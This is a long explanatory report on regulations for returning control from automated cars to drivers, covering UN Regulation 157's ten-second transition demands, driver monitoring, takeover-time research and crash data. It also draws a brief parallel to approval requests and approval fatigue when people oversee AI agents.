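# Rules for returning control from automated vehicles to drivers, and what they offer for the oversight of AI agents

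## How driving is divided between a person and a machine

Vehicle automation moves some or all of the work of driving from a person to sensors and software. Most cars on sale with such systems still need a person for part of the journey, so control passes back and forth between person and machine, and each transfer is called a handoff. Regulators have written binding rules on when an automated system must return control, how it must check that the driver is attentive, and what the vehicle must do if nobody responds.

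AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using software tools such as a browser or a code editor, with limited human direction. Developers often make an agent stop before a risky step, such as making a payment or deleting files, until a person gives permission. This pause, called an approval request, raises the same questions that vehicle regulators have had to settle, namely who is in charge at that moment and whether that person is ready. A person who clicks "approve" out of habit, without having followed the agent's work, is in much the same position as a driver who looks up from a phone when an alarm sounds.

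### The driving task and the levels

The real-time work of driving is called the dynamic driving task. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for assisted driving, divides it into operational functions (steering, accelerating, braking) and tactical ones (planning and deciding on manoeuvres). The task also includes watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing a destination.

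Lane centring and cruise control together take over the most visible part of driving, moving the wheel and the pedals. The driver still has to notice hazards, such as a ladder in the road, and decide what to do about them. A passenger could easily miss that the driver is doing this work, and much of the trouble with handoffs starts because it is hard to see.

Every automated feature also has an operational design domain. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, explains this as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. A domain might be motorways with clear lane markings, in dry weather, below a certain speed. A car can leave its domain by reaching an exit ramp, which is marked on the map, or because fog comes down, which the map doesn't show.

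The usual scale of automation comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a person could, which nobody yet sells). A level describes the feature in use, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 0 on the next. Emergency braking does not count towards any level, because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role. The scale has no legal force of its own, but American and European regulators use its terms.

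The levels that matter for handoffs are 2 to 4, and a single journey can show how they differ. Suppose a woman drives home from work through a few miles of town streets, then along a motorway with a long traffic jam, then off at an exit and through more town streets. On the motorway, a broken-down car is blocking her lane.

At Level 2, assisted driving, her car steers and controls its speed while she supervises. Ford's BlueCruise is one such system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, examined it in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, the driver may take her hands off the wheel, but she must still watch the road continuously, spot hazards and notice when the automation fails. Her attention matters because, above 65 mph, the cruise control in the 2022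 Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because at high speed the sensors may register a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and may or may not react. So if our commuter is travelling at 70 mph when she comes to the broken-down car, she is responsible for seeing it, and if she is reading a message, the car may not brake.

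Level 3, or conditional automation, reached the market in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), and the typical feature is a "traffic jam chauffeur" that works only on certain roads and at certain speeds. The commuter switches it on when she reaches the jam. The system then performs the whole dynamic driving task, including detecting and dealing with the broken-down car, and she may do something else, within the limits her country sets. When the jam clears and traffic moves too fast for the feature, the system issues a transition demand, a formal request that she take back the driving. She has to look up, work out what is around her and take the wheel. If she does nothing, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping.

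At Level 4, no one needs to be ready to take over. Robotaxis are the main example, and in July 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that they were operating in certain cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. The commuter sits in the back, and if the taxi meets a closed road, it has to find another route or stop safely by itself. A private car could have a Level 4 feature that works only on motorways. It would prompt her to drive as the exit approached, and if she had fallen asleep, it would park somewhere safe, delaying her trip home.

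As that last case shows, Levels 3 and 4 can look alike, since at both levels a car may prompt its occupant to drive and then stop without her help. SAE's committee added language to the 2021 edition to clarify the distinction, as its chair discussed in SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*. Newly Possible offers perhaps the clearest test, which is to ask why the person might have to drive. At Level 2, she must drive for the whole trip, even if her hands are off the wheel. At Level 3, she will need to drive if prompted in order to stay safe, whereas in the Level 4 motorway car she will need to drive if prompted in order to reach her destination. A Level 3 design relies on the driver to respond and uses the automatic stop only when she doesn't.

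### Two legal designs

In law, the levels matter less than the choice between two designs. The first is continuous supervision, in which the person never stops being the driver. Regulation 171 takes this approach for Level 2 systems. The system supports the driver without replacing her, so, according to UNECE, her responsibility for control never transfers. When the commuter grabs the wheel to avoid the broken-down car, her legal role doesn't change, because she has been driving since she left the office. SAE's definitions also treat her as the driver, because they assign roles by how engineers designed the system, whatever the person does. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

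This makes it very easy to say who is in charge, but the answer is the same whether or not the driver was looking. A regulator who relies on continuous supervision therefore needs an independent check that it is happening, which is why driver monitoring (sensors and software that judge whether the driver is present, looking at the road or holding the wheel) has become so important at Level 2.

In the second design, fallback on request, the person may do something else until the system requests a takeover. UNECE allows this only for automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), on the ground that only they can handle every situation reasonably expected in their domain without further human input. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is the main international rule for cars that work this way. The handoff in this design has a definite start and end, and rule-makers have to decide how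 much warning to give, what state the person must be in to take control, and what happens if they do not.

Continuous supervision and fallback on request can fail in different ways. Continuous supervision depends on a person noticing danger without a prompt, possibly after an hour in which nothing went wrong. Under fallback on request, she does not have to watch for danger, but the system must detect early enough that she will need to take over. If the system misses a fault, it issues no transition demand, and the person who could have helped may be looking elsewhere, as the rules allow.

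Drivers can confuse Level 2 with Level 3, because a hands-free Level 2 car and a Level 3 car feel alike from the driver's seat until something goes wrong. The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that the better an assistance system works, the more drivers are likely to trust it and the less they supervise it, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation. If this is right, improving a Level 2 system can weaken the human supervision that its legal design depends on.

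### Who makes the rules

In Europe, Japan and several dozen other countries, the technical rules for new cars come largely from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). It meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Despite the commission's name, any UN member state may take part. Carmakers and non-governmental organisations also attend, but only governments vote, as UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019) explains.

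The forum works mainly through a 1958 treaty, which the United Nations (2016) has published in its current form. Under this 1958 Agreement, a new regulation passes unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of being notified, but a country can still decline to apply it. Countries that apply it mostly use type approval, which means permission before sale. A manufacturer submits a type of vehicle to one country's approval authority. The authority, or a testing body it appoints, checks the type against the regulation and declares that it conforms. The manufacturer then certifies that each car it sells is identical to the approved type, and every other country applying the regulation must accept the approval without retesting the car.

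A country that later finds non-conforming cars on its roads reports them to the authority that gave the approval. If the cars breach a technical requirement, the maker has three months to fix the problem, and the authority can extend this deadline by up to three months if no other country objects. If the maker misses the deadline, the authority must withdraw the approval, at least temporarily. Meanwhile, other countries may ban sales of the cars.

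A handoff requirement in a UN regulation, such as a warning time or an attention check, is therefore a condition of sale. A car that fails to meet it should never reach a customer in those countries. Regulation 157 entered into force in January 2021 and now has 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom (United Nations, 2020). The United States, Canada and China are not parties. The same record lists eleven notices of amendments between October 2021 and January 2026, which gives some idea of how often the drafters have had to revise a rule they fixed in advance.

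The three absent countries belong to a parallel agreement of 1998. Its members adopt common technical regulations by consensus, but each then puts them through its own national procedure, and none has to accept another's approvals. In June 2026 the forum adopted identical rules under both agreements for automated driving systems, including vehicles with no driver. The version under the 1958 Agreement appears as Regulation 185 in drafting papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers will have to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules do not cover assisted driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the working party responsible for the rules told the news agency AFP he expected them to enter into force in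 January 2027. UN News reported a wait of about a month, which is hard to reconcile with the six months that the 1958 Agreement allows for objections.

In the United States, by contrast, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, using what the law calls "reasonable care", and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards if something is wrong. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) sets out this system of self-certification. NHTSA writes the federal safety standards, which must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. It has also run compliance tests since 1968, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of its compliance office.

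The federal standards cover only a fairly small part of a vehicle, as NHTSA acknowledges, and were developed around cars with human drivers. The NTSB found in 2026 that the United States still had no performance requirements for driver monitoring, so no federal standard governs how well a Level 2 car checks the driver's attention. The car is still subject to a general duty that no vehicle or part may pose an unreasonable risk to safety. If NHTSA suspects a breach, it can demand information from the maker, open an investigation, and order or encourage a recall. The maker must then tell owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. If it fails in its duties, it faces a penalty of up to $27,168 for each violation.

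This approach can reach features that no rule-maker foresaw, which is an advantage in such a fast-changing field. It is also slow, and it often begins with a crash. NHTSA's investigations generally take between 4 and 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. Not every owner brings the car in, either, and the Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* gives a completion rate of 67 per cent for recalls between 2010 and 2014. That rate comes from a time when a recall nearly always meant a visit to a dealer, and software fixes sent over the air may well have a higher one.

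The NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate, determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot write a standard or order a recall. In its 2026 report on BlueCruise, which concerned two fatal crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania, the NTSB urged NHTSA to require all new cars with Level 2 systems to have driver monitoring that can minimize disengagement and misuse. NHTSA is free to decline. The NTSB also repeated a 2022 recommendation, which has not yet led to a rule, that new vehicles be able to detect a driver impaired by alcohol.

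## How well people supervise automation and take back control

Continuous supervision works only if a driver can keep watching a system that rarely fails, and fallback on request works only if someone who has been reading or typing can drive competently again within seconds. Long before such cars went on sale, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people could do either.

### The irony of automation

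*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result that is the opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate a plant partly because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they then leave that same operator the awkward tasks they could not work out how to automate.

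Once a task is automated, the operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. An operator who has spent a long time watching may overshoot and correct like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsiness. She also needs more skill than usual, because a takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong.

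An operator taking back control also needs to know what is going on. Someone who has been running a plant by hand has a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to work from. Researchers now call this mental picture situation awareness, and describe a person who has lost it as "out of the loop".

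Bainbridge thought it was close to impossible for people to monitor automation effectively. She cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no way to check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

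Operators get less practice as automation improves, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Airlines can send their pilots back to a simulator, but private motorists get no comparable training.

Bainbridge's paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment, and driving a car differs from running a chemical plant. A commuter who uses automation on the motorway still drives through town every day, so her steering skill probably doesn't decline much. In other ways, taking back control is harder in a car. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and she thought that failures lasting only seconds needed a reliable automatic response. A motorway driver may have only seconds to respond, and stopping in a live lane is dangerous.

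### How long a takeover takes

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) measured how drivers respond in the seconds after a car asks them to take control. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h, told them the system was flawless and gave them a task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up, asking the driver to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven. A separate group came upon the same crash while driving by hand, with no warning tone.

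With a five-second warning, drivers first braked deliberately after 2.1 seconds on average and first steered deliberately after 2.3. With seven seconds, they took 3.1 and 3.7. Although these reactions came within the warning time, the way people drove suggests that five seconds is too short. Only a few looked over their shoulder before changing lane. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, but concluded that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups. Three drivers with the shorter warning made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Peak accelerations after the five-second warning averaged 6.8 metres per second squared, against 2.9 for people driving by hand. After the seven-second warning they averaged 5.7, against 1.8, so the two extra seconds did not make up for the time spent not driving.

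The samples were small, with 28 automated and 13 manual drivers in the analysis, mostly in their twenties, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. There is better evidence for the gap between reacting and understanding. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and distinguished the moment when a driver is physically ready, for example with her hands back on the wheel, from her first deliberate steering or braking. Drivers take about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, perhaps because doing so is close to a reflex, but the time they take to steer or brake deliberately varies much more. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore measures the quick and predictable part of a takeover. The missing shoulder checks suggest that even a driver who swerves deliberately may not know what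 is beside her.

All this concerns emergencies, but many handoffs will be routine, such as when an exit is approaching. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system, and then to take back control with no danger ahead. The readers were slower, and their times varied more. Claims Journal (2017) reported times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, so the slowest took far longer than the ten seconds around which UN Regulation 157 is built. This does not prove that a driver needs 25 seconds, because nothing was pressing and people may have finished a paragraph first. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues reported that drivers took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure, depending on what they were doing.

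The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time available. The researchers interpreted this as a matter of motivation as well as ability, because people who have time check their mirrors and shift in their seat before they act. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average. Having one's eyes closed added 1.19, though few studies tested it. Drivers were about a second quicker the second time they took over, and age made no consistent difference.

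The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds cannot serve as a minimum for safe warning, because some drivers take much longer. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), a study of real cars, nevertheless describes it as the generally accepted minimum for taking over safely. The two cars it tested gave far less warning than that, about half a second before they left their lane. Suppose nine drivers take over in two seconds and a tenth needs twelve. The average is three seconds, but a car that gives four seconds' warning still leaves the tenth driver too little time. Real takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, and Zhang and colleagues found that where the average was higher, the spread was wider too. They also pointed out that researchers usually leave out people who never respond, which makes the averages look better than they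 should. They warned against using their results to decide how much warning is safe.

Eriksson and Stanton proposed designing for the whole range of drivers. Recent work agrees. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed warning time suits everyone, but also that too long a warning can do harm, because a driver who sees no reason for the request may take it for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a margin, an approach they call promising but in need of further research. It depends on good predictions, and *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) notes that two people doing the same thing behind the wheel can still take different times to respond.

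### What happens in real cars

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because they are in no physical danger. On the other hand, volunteers know that something is likely to happen, and most of the experiments put the same people through several conditions, which tends to speed them up. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effects more than the exact number of seconds.

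Reported takeovers in real cars are faster than those in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. But such reports probably come largely from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, so they are weak evidence that simulators exaggerate the problem for ordinary drivers, such as commuters reading a newspaper.

Drivers supervising automation can crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo (2018) had 106 people supervise highly reliable automation in real cars on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been explicitly told about the system's limits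 and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object.

These people were paying attention by the usual measures. Victor and colleagues think they did not understand that they had to act, because half an hour of smooth driving had taught them to expect the car to handle the situation. A transition demand signals that the driver must take over. Under continuous supervision, she may get only a reminder to keep watching, which does not signal that she needs to act. The BlueCruise driver who comes up behind a broken-down car at 70 mph is in this position.

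Drivers also have to guess what their cars can handle. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners, most of them with Teslas, who had formed theories from experience. One said that his car had swerved around a deer but would drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another had decided that his car avoided only things that looked like cones. The interviews can't show how common such theories are, because there were so few volunteers and many were recruited online, but they suggest how an owner might come to trust a car to avoid an obstacle that it won't.

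Newer simulator experiments mostly confirm that drivers respond less well when they are supervising automation. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), people supervising a hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than people driving by hand. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) concludes that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to spot a malfunction by themselves.

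Victor and colleagues saw two solutions. Automation could be built not to rely on the driver, or it could be made unmistakable that the driver leads and the car only assists. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) explored something like the second in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. In their simulator, 24 people overtook traffic on a country road while the automation, without warning, steered towards a motorcyclist. In one version, driver and system both applied force to the steering wheel throughout, while in the other the system let go when the driver steered firmly. Drivers felt less in control when the wheel resisted them or the car's steering seemed to conflict with their intentions, but gentle guidance that matched their intentions helped. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because their volunteers were young people from one university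 and the setup left out ordinary features such as audible warnings.

### Weeks on the road with reminders

An hour-long experiment cannot show what drivers learn over a month. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied this on the road by lending volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

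A later trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 29 people drive Volvos for four weeks. Drivers were much more likely to check a phone or eat while using Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. Some grew more distracted over the month, but one group was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests that this group may have spent more time on roads where the system works well, which would fit Bainbridge's argument. The comparison with manual driving is imperfect because people choose when to switch the system on, and they may choose easy stretches where they would have felt free to eat or check a phone anyway.

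IIHS's companion study tested the reminders. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car issued a reminder when a sensor in the steering wheel detected no hands. The drivers covered more than 12,000 miles, according to Electronics360, and received 3,858 reminders, according to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*. That is roughly one every three miles. Malay Mail (2024) reported that drivers responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, and that this mostly stopped the reminders from escalating.

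IIHS researchers found that many drivers quickly learned the interval between reminders. Their prompt responses therefore don't show that they were paying attention, though a designer could read these figures as a success because drivers responded promptly nearly every time. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that people who learn to treat nudging the wheel as paying attention will do that. Like keeping the plant operator's log, responding to reminders is a task that people can complete without taking anything in. The similar problem with approval requests from AI agents is known as approval fatigue.

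### Crash rates

Distraction matters less if the automation prevents more crashes than the distraction causes. A field study of Cadillac owners found some evidence of smoother driving, with hard braking less common when the Level 2 system was on than in manual driving under similar conditions. In *Convenience or safety system?*, which cites that study, Cicchino (2024) looked for an effect on crashes. Her comparison, which the NTSB has cited, covers police-reported crashes in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She concentrated on the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent on motorways and similar roads.

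She had to separate the effect of Level 2 systems from that of simpler safety features in the same cars. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking, for example, had about half the usual rate of rear-end crashes. In BMWs, lane-departure crashes were 11 per cent less frequent with Level 2 than with lane-departure prevention alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. Rogues with Level 2 had 26 per cent fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than those with emergency braking alone, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

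Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the system. The Rogues with Level 2 had 43 per cent fewer rear-end crashes on these roads. Such rare use can hardly account for that difference, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the motorway result too. Lane-departure crashes showed a similar pattern, which was strongest in the dark, so better headlights may have contributed. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that Level 2 prevents crashes, and concluded that people should think of it as a convenience.

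Her figures also do not show that Level 2 causes crashes. They cover early systems, and she knew only whether a car had the system, not whether it was on. In one Volvo trial she cites, drivers used the system for an average of 8 to 20 per cent of motorway miles, depending on the version. If a system is on for a tenth of those miles and doubles the risk while it is on, the car's overall motorway crash rate rises by about 10 per cent. If it halves the risk, the rate falls by about 5 per cent. Her BMW estimate was compatible with anything from a 32 per cent reduction to a 17 per cent increase, so it does not rule out either effect.

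## When an automated car must return control, and what it does if nobody responds

UN Regulation 157 avoids the problem of poor supervision by not relying on the driver to supervise. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which let Level 3 cars keep to a motorway lane by themselves. While the system is on, it must do the whole driving task and manage every situation, including its own failures. The driver may override it at any time. The regulation governs only the vehicle, so national traffic law determines whether the driver may read or watch a film while the system is on.

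The first version capped speed at 60 km/h, which in practice confined the system to traffic jams. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the cap to 130 km/h. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the amended text, though later amendments may have changed some details.

### What starts a transition demand

The system is off whenever the engine starts, and only a deliberate action by the driver can activate it. For the commuter to switch it on in her traffic jam, she must be in her seat with her belt fastened, and the car must detect that she is available to take over. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The weather and the road must be suitable for the system, its self-check must show no relevant fault, and its data recorder must be working. If any of these conditions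 is no longer met, the system must normally issue a transition demand at once.

The regulation distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit, is known in advance. The system must demand that the driver take over, and must do so early enough that the car will stop before the event if the driver never responds. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance and a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects one of these events, or any failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

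The driver can also trigger a transition demand, perhaps without meaning to, by unbuckling her belt, leaving the seat for more than a second or switching on the indicator. If she brakes with no hand on the wheel, the car slows down but keeps steering and issues a transition demand. Otherwise, braking would cancel the automation and leave nobody steering.

Regulation 157 requires the car itself to avoid an obstacle in its lane, so a transition demand is not a collision warning. In the simulator study by Gold and colleagues, by contrast, drivers had five or seven seconds to avoid a wreck. Under the regulation, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system operates. If braking at less than 5 metres per second squared (m/s²) would not prevent an imminent collision, the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes as hard as necessary, may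 swerve, and then carries on driving. The commuter should therefore never have to avoid the broken-down car in her lane herself.

### Ten seconds, and then a stop

Once the demand begins, the system must keep driving. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road, or if a warning jolt that began below 20 km/h brings the car to a halt. The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds it must escalate and, if the car is moving, include a warning that the driver can feel. It then stays at the higher level until she takes over or the car starts its minimum risk manoeuvre.

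The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the start of the demand, and a manufacturer may design the car to wait longer. After a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power, a brake fault or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will have this effect. A system in this state may no longer meet the regulation's requirements, and the regulation requires only that it aim to make a safe return of control possible.

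During the manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder very briefly to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. If she does not, the car stops, the system switches itself off and the hazard lights stay on. The car will not move again until somebody drives it, and the system will not reactivate until the engine is restarted, which is a fairly mild penalty for ignoring the demand.

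A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres during the ten seconds if it does not slow down. Braking from that speed at a steady 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops after about 19 seconds and 524 metres. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 14 seconds and 201 metres.

For a planned exit at 130 km/h, the demand must therefore come at least 524 metres beforehand, and earlier if the car waits longer than ten seconds or brakes more gently. This is easy to arrange, because the exit is on the map. An unplanned event may be much closer. If the sensors detect from 200 metres away that the lane markings are about to end, a car at 130 km/h will reach that point in 5.5 seconds, with almost half of the driver's ten seconds left. The car can slow down to gain time, but it may well have to drive for a while without the markings. The regulation allows for this during the manoeuvre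 itself, by requiring a car that cannot detect the markings to follow a suitable path based on the traffic and the road. The driver therefore gets her full ten seconds only if the system can briefly handle the conditions that triggered the demand.

### Checking that somebody can take over

A transition demand is of little use if the driver is asleep, so the car must check throughout the journey that she is available. It looks for signs such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver operates. If it has not detected at least two such signs within the last 30 seconds, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must issue a transition demand.

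This test is deliberately easy to pass, since it is meant to catch a driver who has fallen asleep or become ill. A driver absorbed in a newspaper still blinks and moves her head, so she passes. The test does not measure how quickly she could understand the traffic around her, which the takeover experiments suggest is the slower part of taking back control.

The car can also take a while to respond if the commuter falls asleep. If she does so just after two signs have confirmed that she is available, the car could treat her as available for another 30 seconds, warn her for 15 and then issue a transition demand lasting ten. The minimum risk manoeuvre would then begin 55 seconds after she fell asleep. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometres in that time, and it would need another nine seconds to stop.

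This example assumes that the car uses the longest interval allowed for each check. A manufacturer can choose shorter intervals, and the system may classify the driver as unavailable at any time, so the warning could start much sooner if a camera detects her eyes closing. The delay could also be longer than 55 seconds, because the ten seconds are a minimum. It is less worrying than the same delay in a Level 2 car, because the system is doing all the driving and the warnings may well wake her. The danger is a severe failure while she is asleep, because the car would then have to stop itself with damaged equipment and no human backup.

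When a transition demand begins, the car must immediately suspend any film, game or other non-driving activity on its own screens. This removes a distraction and also alerts the driver, since even an engrossed viewer will notice that the film has stopped. But it has no effect on a phone or a newspaper, and the regulation does nothing to make the driver put down a handheld device. In the synthesis by Zhang and colleagues, holding a device added more than a second to the average takeover time.

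If the driver responds to the demand only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that she is attentive before it hands over control. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or if her head is turned mainly towards the driving task. A manufacturer may use other criteria that are equally safe. Without this check, the car could hand control to a driver who was startled by the alarm and grabbed the wheel while still looking at her phone. IIHS found that Tesla drivers learned to satisfy a hands-on-wheel sensor with a nudge, and a gaze check makes that harder to do.

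A driver can override the system by steering, without passing the separate attentiveness check. Her steering must exceed a threshold of force and duration, which must vary with signs of her attention, among other factors. If the car detects that her steering is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or ignore the input. This is a reasonable compromise, because a car that refused all steering from a driver who seemed inattentive could lock out someone who had seen a danger the car had missed.

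The rules for the off button are harder to interpret. A driver can normally switch the system off by deliberately using the same control that switched it on, provided she is in control of the steering. Under the ten-second clause, this is a valid response to a transition demand, but the clause on deactivation during a demand lists only overriding the system and taking hold of the wheel attentively. If the ten-second clause governs, a driver with her hands on the wheel and her eyes on her phone could press the button and get control back without an attention check. The drafters probably did not intend this, but the United Nations text does not rule it out.

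When a Level 3 system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to Level 2 or any other mode that keeps steering or controlling its speed. The driver gets all of the driving back, so she cannot assume that the car is still doing some of it. The car may give her corrective steering support that gradually fades, which could help if she overcorrects at first. Emergency braking stays on.

### Whether ten seconds is enough

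The regulation requires the demand to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but it gives no reason for choosing ten seconds and cites no calculation or experiment. Manufacturers, by contrast, must support their choices with documented evidence, including which signs they use to judge whether a driver is available and how often the system checks for them.

The experiments suggest that ten seconds is ample for a typical driver, since the average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' synthesis took 2.72 seconds. But the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A car travelling at 130 km/h that began its manoeuvre after ten seconds would have stopped before that driver took over.

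Failing to respond within ten seconds is not necessarily dangerous, because the driver can still take over while the car is braking. At 130 km/h, this gives her about 19 seconds in total, and a manufacturer can allow longer. But a driver who responds late takes control of a car that is slowing sharply with its hazard lights on, perhaps with a truck close behind, which is harder than taking over a few seconds earlier.

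A longer minimum would have drawbacks too. In an unplanned event, giving the driver more time means the system must keep driving for longer in conditions it may not handle well. Liang and colleagues also found that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Ten seconds looks like a workable compromise, but there is little reason to think that nine or twelve would be clearly worse.

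The check the car makes at the end of those seconds is easier to criticise. Looking at the road is a better sign that a driver is ready than holding the wheel, but in the Volvo experiment 28 per cent of drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. The comparison is imperfect, because those drivers were supervising the car and had received no request to take over. Still, the result suggests that a camera can confirm where a driver is looking without showing that she has understood what is there.

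### Stopping on a motorway

The minimum risk manoeuvre must end in the place that offers the "greatest minimisation of risk" achievable in the circumstances. Possible places include the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's current lane. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Stopping in lane is not especially dangerous in a traffic jam, because the cars behind are moving slowly. But a driver following at 130 km/h who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 235 metres to stop.

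The regulation accepts some extra risk to other traffic so that the car can reach a better place to stop. In an ordinary lane change, the car may not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s². During the minimum risk manoeuvre, this limit rises to 3.7 m/s², and the car only has to aim to stay within it. The car may also leave a gap of half a second instead of a full second when moving towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane. Normally it must wait at least three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before it begins to change lanes, to give other drivers some warning.

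A car that can change lanes may still be unable to reach the shoulder. There may be no shoulder, the next lane may be full, or the failure that started the manoeuvre may have disabled a sensor the car needs to detect traffic behind it. In these cases the car stops where it is. Some Level 2 cars respond badly to a stopped car in a live lane. If a 2022 Mustang Mach-E came up behind it at 70 mph on cruise control, the driver might have to notice the danger herself.

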